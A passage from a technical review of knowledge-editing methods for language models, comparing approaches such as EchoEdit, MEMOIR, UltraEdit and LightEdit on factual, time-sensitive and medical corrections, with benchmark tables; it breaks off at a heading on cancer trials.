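Shi and colleagues' method, EchoEdit, leaves the weights unchanged. It collects facts within a few steps of the edited one from an external database and adds related entities from the model's own knowledge. A language model then writes a rule for updating this collection and removing what is irrelevant. A small planning model, trained on the output of a larger one such as GPT-4o, splits each question into steps, so the method doesn't depend on silent two-step recall. For each step, the system compares an answer from the collection with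 one that the model gives with the edited fact in its prompt. If the two differ, another component chooses between them.

The results are percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DecKER also leaves the weights unchanged. It has the model plan its reasoning with the facts masked out, then inserts the new facts.

| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | MeLLo | DecKER | EchoEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE, false facts | 7.1 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 58.2 | 68.6 |
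| MQuAKE, real changes | 45.3 | 43.6 | 58.9 | 81.7 | 89.4 |
| RippleEdits, popular subjects | 8.0 | 8.2 | 26.2 | 46.8 | 53.1 |
| RippleEdits, random subjects | 9.4 | 9.1 | 33.5 | 45.9 | 53.7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EchoEdit led on three of the four tests and came a close second on real changes.

Most of EchoEdit's advantage depends on the collected facts. Without them, its score on false facts fell from 68.6% to 32.8%, while removing the planner lowered it only to 56.5%. Both benchmarks take their facts from Wikidata, and EchoEdit appears to use the same database, so the collection may contain the facts that the questions need, including ones the model doesn't know. The results are good evidence that looking facts up helps, but they don't show that the model has connected a correction with its own knowledge.

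### Which other beliefs should change?

All these tests assume that someone knows which answers are right after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, question this assumption. They treat editing as belief revision, the question in philosophy of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. In the classical theory, an agent whose beliefs contradict the new information should give up those that explain and inform the least. But philosophers have proposed many standards for choosing which beliefs to give up and haven't agreed on one.

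An edit can leave open what else should change. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country. Ordinary corrections can raise the same problem, since an edit recording that the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify where he lives instead. More extreme edits have consequences that nobody can list. If the moon were made of cheese, we would also have to decide whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

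An edit also lacks the context that people use to interpret a claim, such as who made it and why. The triple that replaces Sunak with Starmer is the same whether the old answer is outdated or was always wrong, but the model should keep giving the old answer to questions about the past only if that answer was once correct.

EchoEdit shows how easily an editing method can accidentally answer a question that the correction leaves open. In one example from Shi and colleagues, an edit changes Obama's birthplace from Kenya to Hawaii, and the generated rule then changes his citizenship from Kenyan to American. The new birthplace makes this change more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since people can be citizens of a country they weren't born in.

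Many consequences of a correction are only probable, which makes them hard to score. If biologists classify a newly discovered species as a vertebrate, for example, experts could reasonably disagree about how likely it is to be venomous. The answer also depends on other beliefs, so a surprising answer from an edited model may be a reasonable conclusion from the model's other beliefs rather than a fault in the edit.

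Hase and colleagues also doubt that current methods trigger any revision. Models learn to predict the next token from a fixed body of text, which doesn't obviously teach them to revise old beliefs when they learn something new. A model may not even have a single set of beliefs to revise if it imitates different authors in different contexts.

### A test against an ideal reasoner

To obtain a clear standard, Hase and colleagues used Wikidata entities to build an artificial world where some facts depend on others, such as a person's occupation on where they studied. They trained a small model with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens of text about this world. For comparison, they built a Bayesian agent, an ideal reasoner that updates its probabilities according to the evidence.

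The agent counts how often the text gives each object o for a subject s and relation r, and adds one to each count so that no object has a probability of zero:

P(o | s, r) = (1 + count of o) / (sum of 1 + count over all objects)

For a fact that depends on another, it averages over the possibilities:

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school | person)

where the sum runs over all schools. Suppose that 80% of the graduates of school A and 10% of those of school B are architects, and that the agent is 95% sure that a person attended A and otherwise assumes B. The probability that this person is an architect is then 0.95 · 0.8 + 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.765. If an edit reverses the probabilities of the two schools, it falls to 0.135. The agent treats each edit as a set number of new observations, for instance 1,000.

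The researchers made the same edits to the language model with LoRA, and counted how often its answers matched the agent's, in percent:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 96 | 100 |
| Dependent fact about the same subject | 93 | 76 |
| Dependent fact, only where the agent changes its answer | 97 | 1 |

When an edited fact implied a new answer to another question, the model almost never gave that answer. In one case, an edit changed the place where a woman had studied, which should have made "politician" her most likely occupation instead of "Hollywood producer". The model learned the new place but didn't make this inference. It also failed to accept the sentence stating that the new fact "is true", but this is weaker evidence about editing because the model already handled such sentences poorly before the edit.

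The 1% figure depends partly on how this world works. A person's occupation there depends only on where they studied, so the agent uses sentences about that person's occupation only as data about graduates in general. For a real person, such sentences would be good evidence that the old answer is still right. If an operator corrects the university of a well-known architect, the model should still call her an architect. Hase and colleagues accept that researchers could choose a different ideal agent. They also tested only one editing method and one very small model.

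The objection is weakest when the consequence is certain. If Starmer is prime minister, the prime minister's wife is Starmer's wife under any theory of belief revision, yet edited models often get questions like this wrong. Describing the event instead of giving only a triple also answers part of the complaint about missing context.

Pinter and Elhadad go further in a 2023 critique that Hase and colleagues cite. They argue that language models shouldn't serve as editable stores of facts, and they recommend alternatives such as updating the documents that a retrieval system uses. Hase and colleagues reply that operators need control over individual beliefs in the model itself. They also point to evidence that models may have some ability to revise beliefs sensibly, since models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative. Until editing methods can use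 this ability, an operator can settle the open questions by hand, for example with separate edits for the new chancellor and the party leader.

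## Can editing keep a model current after its training cutoff?

Editing can keep a short list of facts current, but it can't yet keep up with everything that changes. When ROME and MEMIT apply real changes one after another, they break the model within a few hundred edits. Newer methods last for thousands of edits, and one lasts for 2 million, though the effect of that many edits on the model's other abilities wasn't tested. In the largest comparison on real changes, looking facts up at answer time beat every editing method tested.

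### What is special about facts that change

An outdated answer stays true of its period, but an ordinary triple has no place for a date. A full record would need time stamps:

(United Kingdom, prime minister, Rishi Sunak, October 2022 to July 2024)

(United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer, from July 2024)

ROME can't easily store both Starmer as the current prime minister and Sunak as the prime minister in 2023, because it makes an edit apply whatever text comes first, as in "In 2023, the prime minister of the United Kingdom was". The edited layer will probably return something close to the value for Starmer there too, and only later layers could use the year to recover Sunak. The next change of prime minister will also require another edit to the same key.

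A second difficulty is that the new fact may involve someone who wasn't in the model's training data. A model with a cutoff in early 2024 already contains information about Starmer as leader of the opposition, and may also contain whom he married. If an unknown newcomer takes office, an edit can make the model output the name, but the model has no other information about the person. Editing a fact about a company founded after the cutoff is difficult for a similar reason, because the early layers have few stored properties to retrieve for its name. Every further fact about the company needs its own edit.

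Changes also come in groups, as after the 2024 election, and those that share the subject "United Kingdom" also share a key.

Few studies test whether a model edited with a current fact still remembers what was true before. The benchmarks AToKE and ChronoEdit measure consistency over time, but *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) describes both as limited in scale and scope. The usual locality questions can't replace such tests, because most are about a different subject rather than the same subject in an earlier year.

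### Facts that carry their own date

Putting the date in the question is one way to avoid a clash between past and present facts. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with CRAFT, a Chinese dataset that anyone can extend with a script as new figures appear. One part contains 4,468 monthly figures from China's National Bureau of Statistics for July 2024 to June 2025, and the other contains 7,800 entries from the 2023 and 2024 accounts of 390 listed companies. A company's total assets for 2024 don't make the 2023 figure false, so each edit adds a figure instead of replacing one.

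CRAFT also includes questions that combine two edits. If one edit gives a company's total assets as 2 million and another gives its liabilities as 1 million, the model should answer that the company's debt ratio is 0.5. In most other benchmarks, a follow-up question depends on one edit and a fact the model learned before the edit.

Tang and colleagues first checked how much of each benchmark five models could answer before any editing. The models could answer between 35% and 76% of the questions about real changes in MQuAKE, and between 22% and 52% of ZsRE. For CRAFT, the highest share was 1.8%. Scores on the older benchmarks therefore partly measure what models had learned before the edit. CRAFT's more recent facts aren't the only reason for its low figure, since a model can be trained on a company's balance sheet and still not reproduce the numbers.

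Tang and colleagues report that when new facts kept arriving on CRAFT, ROME and WISE gradually degraded the model and rarely made a successful edit. Successive figures often share a subject, which probably contributes to ROME's failure. IKE and EREN, which put facts into the prompt, gave uneven results. LTE, which trains the model to use such facts, changed too many unrelated answers.

Their own method, KEDAS, trains a LoRA adapter once to make the model follow corrections in its prompt. Later edits don't change the weights. The system stores each fact as a question with its answer, as a statement, and as a statement with an alias ("MSFT" for "Microsoft"). For each user question, a retriever looks for matching facts and a trained classifier discards irrelevant ones. If any remain, the model answers with the adapter switched on. Otherwise, the original model answers alone. Tang and colleagues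 report large gains over earlier methods on every measure, but KEDAS had an advantage on CRAFT because its training examples came from another part of the same dataset.

### Half a million changes in five months

Thede and colleagues built WikiBigEdit, at the time the largest set of real factual changes used to test editing methods. They compared successive copies of Wikidata from 1 February to 1 July 2024 and collected the new and changed facts. These gave them 506,035 questions with answers, divided into eight time intervals with 26,790 to 121,754 questions each.

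Before turning the facts into questions, they removed names in non-Roman characters, names of more than five words, and every case in which one subject and relation had several objects. The last filter avoids ambiguous questions, but it may also remove some of the facts with the most recorded changes, since Wikidata often lists former office holders beside the current one.

Language models then wrote the questions, along with a plain rewording of each and a version in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. To test locality, each changed fact is paired with one that has a similar subject and relation but whose answer should stay the same. About 3.9% of the changes could be chained into two-step questions. For example, podcasts are named after the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, and these two facts combine into one question that doesn't mention the iPod. Both facts are among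 the edits, so the model has received all the information it needs to answer.

The five models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and xGen-7B. Before any update, they failed 82% of the questions on average. They did worse on facts from 2023 and 2024 than on older ones, and on names that are rare in training text.

### The editors collapse

Thede and colleagues tracked the accuracy of ROME, MEMIT, WISE and R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME intended to survive longer series of edits, over the first 10,000 updates to Llama-2-7B. ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which edits a copy of one matrix, avoided collapse and at first added new facts, but its accuracy then declined steadily to about the level of the unedited model by 10,000 updates.

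MEMIT failed here despite its earlier success with 10,000 edits to GPT-J. That test stored all the facts in a single calculation, which could balance them against each other, and scored them by a lenient two-way comparison. In a long series of edits, each calculation starts from a matrix that the previous ones have already changed.

### Looking up facts and fine-tuning on them

Retrieval did far better. The system stored all the questions and answers, found the two closest to each new question and put them in the prompt. It answered the edited questions almost perfectly, but the store contained those exact questions. On reworded questions, which are a better test, it scored 78.6%, or 66.2% when a character asked the question. Answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed the same. Once the store held all of WikiBigEdit, answering took at most twice as long.

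It barely helped with two-step questions. The system found the first fact in fewer than half of the cases, the second less often, and both in only about 10%. The second fact was probably harder to find because the question doesn't name the entity that links the two facts, so it doesn't resemble the second one. MeLLo avoids this by splitting the question. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models did hardly better than with the first one alone. Retrieval also became less accurate on reworded questions from earlier intervals as the store grew, because a wrong entry was more likely to be the closest match.

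The other comparison was plain fine-tuning with small LoRA matrices, which doesn't slow the model down at answer time. The model learned new facts well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, but its performance then fell to the starting level or below, especially on locality and two-step questions. Thede and colleagues prevented much of this decline by merging the new LoRA matrices with the previous ones after each interval, using an average with a weight of 0.25. The merged model learned more slowly at first but overtook ordinary fine-tuning after about 100,000 updates and forgot little. Later training sometimes improved its answers to earlier questions.

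Averaged over all eight intervals and five models, fine-tuning matched or beat the specialized editors on all five measures, and merging improved it further. Fine-tuning had one advantage, since it went over all the questions of an interval ten times, while the editors worked through them in sequence. But an operator with a month of changes to make can also go over them repeatedly, so the result is relevant in practice.

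### How small side effects add up

After one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the small shifts in the outputs for other keys hardly matter. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, examined what happens when thousands of them add up. They write the change made by edit i as the product of two vectors:

Δᵢ = αᵢβᵢᵀ, so that Δᵢk = (βᵢᵀk)αᵢ

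The influence vector α is the direction in which the edit pushes the output. The activation vector β determines how strongly a key k triggers that push. After a series of edits, the output for the key kₑ of one edited fact contains its own change and a contribution from every other edit. The superimposed noise is the difference that the other edits make to the squared length of the total change:

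noiseₑ = ‖Σᵢ Δᵢkₑ‖² − ‖Δₑkₑ‖²

Suppose that every α has length 1 and that an edit's own key triggers its full change, while every other edit contributes a share of 0.03. This is about the share that Guo and colleagues measured for similar subjects in the diffusion model LLaDA. With n other edits, and a cosine of c between any two influence vectors, the noise is

0.03²·n + 2·0.03·c·n + 0.03²·c·n(n − 1)

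The intended change has a squared length of 1, so these values can be compared with 1:

| Other edits | Perpendicular (c = 0) | Slight overlap (c = 0.1) | Same direction (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 97 | 960 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 9,068 | 90,600 |

If the edits push in perpendicular directions, the noise grows in proportion to the number of edits, but if they overlap even slightly, it grows roughly with the square of that number. The example is exaggerated, because real shares differ in size and can be negative, so some contributions cancel. But it explains how a method can pass every test after one edit and fail after a thousand.

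It also suggests two remedies: making other keys trigger each edit less, and making the edits push in different directions. AlphaEdit's projection does the first, and Cao and colleagues confirmed in GPT-2 XL that other edits' keys triggered AlphaEdit's changes much less than MEMIT's. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B, the success of edits fell as the noise rose, slowly at first and then sharply beyond a certain level. Models edited with MEMIT could no longer write coherent text when the noise was very high.

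Cao and colleagues' method, DeltaEdit, adds the second remedy to AlphaEdit. Before each edit, it measures how much earlier edits already change the output for the new key. If that change is unusually large, DeltaEdit restricts the search for the new value to directions nearly perpendicular to those of earlier edits. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the new answer was the model's top choice for 93.9% of the edited prompts, compared with 77.1% for AlphaEdit and none for MEMIT. DeltaEdit's figure was only 56.5% on paraphrases, and the right answer was still the top choice for only 34.2% of questions about similar subjects. On ZsRE, it had almost no advantage over AlphaEdit.

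These results support noise as a cause of the decline, since DeltaEdit reduced the noise and more edits survived. Noise may not be the only cause, because in GPT-2 XL DeltaEdit reduced it only modestly but still prevented much of the decline.

The number of perpendicular directions is also limited. The edited matrix in Llama-3-8B has 4,096-dimensional outputs, so at most 4,096 edits can be perpendicular to one another. DeltaEdit blocks at most three quarters of the dimensions, or 3,072, to leave room for new edits. The test with 3,000 edits therefore stopped close to the point where full protection is no longer possible.

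### The weights grow

The accumulated changes also show up in the size of the edited matrix. Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, measured its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, in Llama-2-7B:

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 | 117 |
| 10 | 118 | 117 |
| 50 | 143 | 118 |
| 100 | 269 | 122 |
| 500 | – | 6,307 |
| 1,000 | – | 9,291 |

ROME more than doubled the norm within 100 edits. MEMIT barely changed it in the first 100 edits, then multiplied it by about 50 between 100 and 500 edits. With MEMIT, the largest entry rose from 0.7 to almost 200 by the end.

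One likely reason for such a jump is feedback. MEMIT changes the matrix in proportion to the gap between the value the matrix returns and the value it should return. When earlier edits distort the outputs, they widen the gap for the next fact, so the next change is larger and distorts the outputs further.

Li and Chu also found that much of each weight change is unnecessary. Setting the smallest 80% of its entries to zero didn't hurt the edits overall, and it slowed, but didn't stop, the decline over a series of 500 MEMIT edits.

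Damage on this scale spreads beyond the edited facts. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, tested sequentially edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B on general benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions where guessing would score about 25%, the unedited model scored 68.1%. Editing lowered the score to 36.6% with AlphaEdit, 26.9% with ROME and 23.5% with MEMIT. On TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, the score fell from 51.8% to 4.0% with AlphaEdit and to almost zero with ROME and MEMIT.

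### MEMOIR: separate space for each edit

If the damage comes from edits overwriting one another, a method can give each edit its own part of the memory. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a second matrix, initially all zeros, beside one feed-forward matrix. For each edit, the method finds the 4,096 strongest of the 14,336 numbers that enter the layer. A fixed shuffle maps their positions to a set of columns, and the edit may change only those columns.

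The pattern also identifies the edit later, because a reworded question produces similar numbers and so a similar pattern. MEMOIR compares each new question's pattern with all the stored ones and uses the columns of the closest match. If even that match overlaps too little, the added matrix stays off and the original model answers. This protects unrelated answers much better than a change that is always active.

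Wang and colleagues made ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Each cell gives efficacy, generalization and locality, in that order:

| Method | 1,000 edits | 7,000 edits | 15,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.84 / 0.77 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.00 |
| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.37 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.31 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.28 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.66 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.41 / 1.00 |
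| MEMOIR | 0.94 / 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.85 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.98 |

MEMOIR still loses some corrections, probably because its edits share columns. Each edit uses 29% of the columns, so if the patterns were random, about 4,300 of the 15,000 edits would have changed any given column. The edits interfere less because no two use quite the same combination of columns.

The corrections are also narrow. In a test with 75 edits to GPT-J, Wang and colleagues checked for the new knowledge in text that differed more from the edited prompts. MEMOIR scored 0.99 on the edits themselves but 0.38 on this text, where WISE scored 0.37 and the unedited model scored 0.21.

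### Suppressing the old answer

Jung and colleagues' method, LightEdit, avoids accumulating changes to the model by storing corrections as text. It retrieves the five stored facts closest to each question, and a small trained model selects the relevant ones. If none are relevant, the unedited model answers without them. Otherwise, LightEdit adds the relevant facts to the prompt and lowers the probability of the first word of the old answer.

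Suppression is meant for when the model ignores the prompt and repeats what it learned in training. In one example, the model's old answer is that the software engineer Watts Humphrey attended the Illinois Institute of Technology, and the corrected answer is the University of Michigan. Making "Illinois" less likely as the first word is enough to get the model to begin the new answer. Suppressing only the first word of the old answer worked better than suppressing every word.

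After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B, LightEdit scored 95.4% on the edited questions and 94.8% on reworded ones, and kept 99.7% of unrelated answers. Without the step that suppresses the old answer, the first two scores were both 89.8%. General abilities stayed at the level of the unedited model, but Jung and colleagues warn that the method may be sensitive to the strength of the suppression.

Suppression is risky for facts that change. If a user asks who was prime minister in 2023 and the system classifies the correction about Starmer as relevant, suppression makes the right answer less likely. Jung and colleagues' three benchmarks, ZsRE, CounterFact and RippleEdits, weren't designed to test this.

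### Two million edits

*UltraEdit* reports by far the longest series. The method of Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, changes the original weights, but it doesn't need to know the subject of a fact and doesn't search for a value. For each edit, it records two things at the position of the answer. One is the hidden state h that enters the edited matrix, and the other is the gradient at the matrix's output. It then computes the weight change for a whole batch in one step:

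Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV

The rows of H are the hidden states, and the rows of V are the desired changes in output. As in MEMIT, the formula balances achieving those output changes against keeping the weight change small.

The part that makes long series possible is a running normalization. Every batch of edits shifts the typical size of the hidden states and gradients inside the model. UltraEdit keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ over all edits so far and rescales each new measurement z to

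(z − μ) / σ

With the normalization, a large gradient that only reflects drift from earlier edits no longer causes a large weight change. This should limit the kind of feedback that may be behind MEMIT's growing weights. After 20,000 ZsRE edits, efficacy averaged 84.5% across three models. It was 36.2% without the normalization and 1.1% when Gu and colleagues stopped updating the mean and standard deviation during the series.

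They also tested the method on WikiBigEdit and on a new set of over 2 million questions from Wikidata. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent:

| Test | Edits | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBigEdit | 17,000 | 79.6 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | 500,000 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 52.3 |
| New Wikidata set | 20,000 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 68.7 |
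| New Wikidata set | 2,000,000 | 83.5 | 79.1 | 78.1 |

This result supersedes Thede and colleagues' conclusion that methods which change the original weights collapse early, but about three in ten WikiBigEdit corrections still didn't hold after 500,000 edits. On reworded questions, UltraEdit scored 63.6%, below the 78.6% that Thede and colleagues measured for retrieval on the same benchmark, although they averaged over other models and intervals. The score on two-step questions was only 35.6% after 17,000 edits, and there is no result for 500,000.

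Losses elsewhere in the model are harder to judge. After 20,000 edits, Llama-3 scored almost the same as before on four general benchmarks, including MMLU, but Gu and colleagues didn't repeat this test after 2 million edits. To save costs, they had a language model judge the answers on ZsRE only, so the scores for the longest series of edits are based on exact matching alone.

Batching may explain part of UltraEdit's success. In Gu and colleagues' tests, most methods received 100 edits at a time, and AlphaEdit still scored 74.3% on ZsRE after 20,000 edits to Llama-3. When Wang and colleagues made edits one at a time in the same model, AlphaEdit had collapsed at 7,000. Applying 20,000 edits in batches of 100 changes the weights only 200 times, and the number of changes may matter more than the number of facts. Batching didn't always prevent failure, though, since AlphaEdit scored zero in Mistral-7B.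 An operator who can wait should still collect corrections and apply them together.

### How many facts change?

WikiBigEdit gives a rough rate for comparison. Its 506,035 questions cover 151 days, or about 3,350 a day. At that rate, the longest tested series would last this long:

| Method | Largest test on a Llama-3 model | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| LightEdit | 1,000 edits | 7 hours |
| DeltaEdit | 3,000 edits | 21 hours |
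| MEMOIR | 15,000 edits | 4 to 5 days |
| UltraEdit, on WikiBigEdit | 500,000 edits | 5 months |
| UltraEdit, on its own dataset | 2,000,000 edits | 20 months |

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Jung and colleagues found that one AlphaEdit edit took about 14 seconds, so a day's changes would take about 13 hours even if they were made one at a time.

However, the rate counts changes to Wikidata, not all of which reflect changes in the world. A volunteer adding a missing fact counts as much as a change of government. The questions include which continent the Russian city of Krasnodar is in and who supervised the medieval scholar Omar Khayyám, and neither answer changed in 2024. Only 10,409 of the questions, about 2%, have a date showing when the fact applied. The models could also answer 18% of the questions before any update. On the other hand, Thede and colleagues' filters removed many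 real changes, such as those involving names in other scripts.

Few operators need all of this. An operator who wants a model to name the current heads of government, ministers and company leaders might need a few hundred corrections a year, or a few thousand if less prominent offices are included. MEMOIR and UltraEdit have handled edits in that range. But the old answers remain true of their period, and the tests of long series of edits don't check whether the edited model can still name the previous officeholder.

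## Can editing correct dangerous medical misconceptions?

Editing can often teach a model the right answer to a medical question, but the correction rarely carries over to its treatment advice. In a 2026 test on the results of recent cancer trials, none of 12 methods clearly improved treatment recommendations, even when the model had learned the results almost perfectly.

### What makes a medical correction demanding

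Suppose a model advises a healthy 65-year-old to start taking daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American doctors, recommended this for many men of that age in 2009 and left the choice to doctor and patient in 2016. In 2022 it recommended against starting at 60 or older, because the risk of bleeding cancels out the benefit.

Users are more likely to describe a father with high blood pressure and ask what he should take than to ask what the panel recommends, so the correction has to change the model's advice about patients as well as its answers to exam questions. It also has to preserve related facts, such as that aspirin is still a standard treatment after a heart attack. This is difficult because both facts have the subject "aspirin" and can therefore share a key. The panel has already changed its position twice, so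 the operator may have to edit the same belief again.

A less dangerous case shows how an old medical belief can return after an edit. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-3.1-8B which material dentists use in its pure form. The model answered "amalgam", but the right answer is gold. They then used MEMIT to change the answer to "gold" and had the model reason before answering. It answered "amalgam" again, and some of its reasons contradicted each other.

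### Adapters whose strength depends on the question

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models*, introduced MedLaSA, which they present as the first editing method for medical language models. Like LoRA, it trains two small matrices, A and B, beside the original matrix W in each layer:

h = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

The rank r sets the size of the added matrices, and α sets how strongly they act. Ordinary LoRA uses the same values in every layer, while MedLaSA sets them by causal tracing. For each question, summing the traced effects over the subject's tokens and rescaling them to between 0 and 1 gives each layer l an impact I, and

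α(l) = α₀ · I(l)

An α₀ of 24 worked best in the tests. With that value, a layer with an impact of 0.5 gets an α of 12, and the added matrices have no effect in the layer with the lowest impact. MedLaSA sets the rank for each layer in a similar way, but uses the impacts for the whole dataset.

A reworded version of the edited question should produce nearly the same pattern of strengths, while an unrelated question should produce a different pattern that weakens the edit. But the system has to trace every question, which would make answers slow because tracing requires a separate run of the model for each token and layer.

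Xu and colleagues tested two medical models with 7 billion parameters, ChatDoctor and Meditron, on two tasks. MedCF inserts false facts, for example by changing a side effect of the malaria drug primaquine from nausea to "stinging". MedFE teaches the model an expert's explanation of an exam fact, such as why levels of the hormone adiponectin fall in obesity. They made one edit at a time and scored the answers by matching tokens, which is lenient. These are the results for ChatDoctor, in percent:

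| Method | False facts: edited question | False facts: other answers about the subject kept | Explanations: edited question | Explanations: reworded question | Explanations: other answers on the topic kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 72.0 | 91.9 | 94.5 | 88.6 | 83.2 |
| ROME | 72.7 | 61.2 | 84.0 | 69.4 | 92.9 |
| MEMIT | 82.2 | 62.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 95.8 |
| MedLaSA | 72.4 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 93.6 | 89.3 |

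The second column matters most for a correction like the one about aspirin. MEMIT inserted the most false facts but changed 38% of the model's other answers about the same subject, while MedLaSA changed fewer than 5%. LoRA changed 8%, so most of MedLaSA's advantage over MEMIT comes from using adapters at all.

When the researchers set the strengths at random, the average score on explanations was about 86%, compared with about 91% for traced strengths. The higher score with tracing seems to conflict with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it. But the traced strengths may help separate similar questions from unrelated ones, even if they are a poor guide to where a fact is stored.

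Neither task starts from a mistake the model makes. MedCF replaces right answers with wrong ones, and Xu and colleagues didn't select the MedFE facts for being unknown to the model.

### From exam questions to patients

Chen and colleagues did start from mistakes. Their benchmark, MedEditBench, draws on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedExQA, that come with written explanations. They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B and built three sets of questions for each model:

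- Questions that the model got wrong, but could answer after reading the explanation. These are the edits.
- New questions about a described patient that depend on the same medical fact. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them, and the researchers kept those that the model being edited got wrong.
- Questions on other topics that the model got right, which test whether it retains what it knew.

By construction, each model starts at 0% on the first two sets and 100% on the third. After each edit, the researchers reordered the answer options of the edited question and had the model reason before answering. These are the results on MedMCQA for single edits that insert only the right answer, in percent:

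| Method | LLaMA-8B: edited | LLaMA-8B: new patient | LLaMA-8B: retained | Qwen-7B: edited | Qwen-7B: new patient | Qwen-7B: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.6 | 70.8 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 77.0 |
| ROME | 32.7 | 29.6 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 19.3 | 56.0 |
| MEMIT | 28.3 | 25.2 | 64.8 | 47.0 | 30.0 | 57.0 |
| GRACE | 36.0 | 29.2 | 80.7 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| AnyEdit | 36.6 | 25.5 | 78.9 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 83.0 |
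| AlphaEdit | 43.9 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 51.0 | 42.0 | 64.0 |

Most methods corrected fewer than half of the errors. The true effect is probably smaller, because each question has four options and a model that guesses gets about a quarter right. In Qwen, GRACE scored exactly the same when the researchers used much longer texts for the edits, which suggests that its stored edits never took effect. If so, its scores are roughly those of the unedited model under these test conditions. Compared with those scores, AlphaEdit gained 28 points on the edited questions but only 10 on new patients.

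This also means that editing didn't cause all the losses on the third set. Some of the right answers were probably unstable before editing.

### Editing in the reasons

Chen and colleagues suspected that a bare answer gives a model too little to learn from. They compared it with two longer texts, the explanation from the exam dataset and a rationale that the model wrote itself. To produce the rationale, they showed the model the question, the right answer and the explanation, and asked it to reason step by step towards the answer. They inserted the rationale with the usual editing methods.

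The self-written rationale worked best. Averaged over the three measures and over the methods compared, it raised scores over the bare answer by 7.7 points in LLaMA-8B, 11.3 in LLaMA-3B and 6.3 in Qwen. The gains in LLaMA-8B on MedMCQA were mostly on the edited questions (in percent):

| Method | Edited: answer only | Edited: rationale | New patient: answer only | New patient: rationale | Retained: answer only | Retained: rationale |
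|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6 | 66.5 | 41.6 | 50.3 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| MEMIT | 28.3 | 52.0 | 25.2 | 36.4 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9 | 58.4 | 31.2 | 36.6 | 86.7 | 78.9 |

With AlphaEdit, using the rationale corrected more errors but lowered knowledge retention by almost 8 points. Even with LoRA, the best method here, the model gave wrong answers for half of the new patients.

A further experiment suggests why the rationale helps. When LLaMA-8B had to answer at once, without reasoning, AlphaEdit with a bare answer scored 62.3% on the edited questions, well above the 43.9% it reached when the model reasoned first. With a rationale, the scores were 64.8% and 58.4%. ROME and MEMIT show the same pattern. A bare answer seems to change what the model says immediately but leave the old line of reasoning in place, as with the dental gold. After a rationale edit, the model answered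 "gold" and explained that gold resists corrosion and is compatible with the body. (LoRA is an exception, since it scored higher when the model reasoned first.)

Another model can also write the rationale. In a smaller test, rationales by DeepSeek-V3 mostly worked better than the edited model's own, although they worked worse with MEMIT in LLaMA-8B. Chen and colleagues still prefer self-written rationales because a hospital then doesn't need to send sensitive data to an outside model.

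Editing with a wrong rationale would add a new medical error to the weights. DeepSeek-V3 checked samples of the rationales, and three people reviewed some of its judgments. These checks found unsupported claims in 0% to 4% of the sampled rationales, depending on the model and dataset, so someone would have to read each rationale before using it.

### Damage to other medical knowledge

Medical corrections accumulate, so Chen and colleagues also tested up to 100 edits in a row. LoRA was often the best method for single edits, but its performance fell to almost zero after 50 to 100 edits. MEMIT also declined quickly, and AlphaEdit held up best. Edits that included a rationale lasted longer than those that gave only the answer.

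The researchers then tested the edited models on MMLU's exam questions. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, accuracy on medical subjects fell by 9.5 points in LLaMA-8B, 9.3 in LLaMA-3B and 28.3 in Qwen. On other subjects, the two LLaMA models lost about 3 points. Qwen's score on grade-school math problems rose from 81.9% to 83.6%. An operator who checks only general abilities could therefore miss serious damage in medicine, the field the edits were meant to improve.

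### New results from cancer trials

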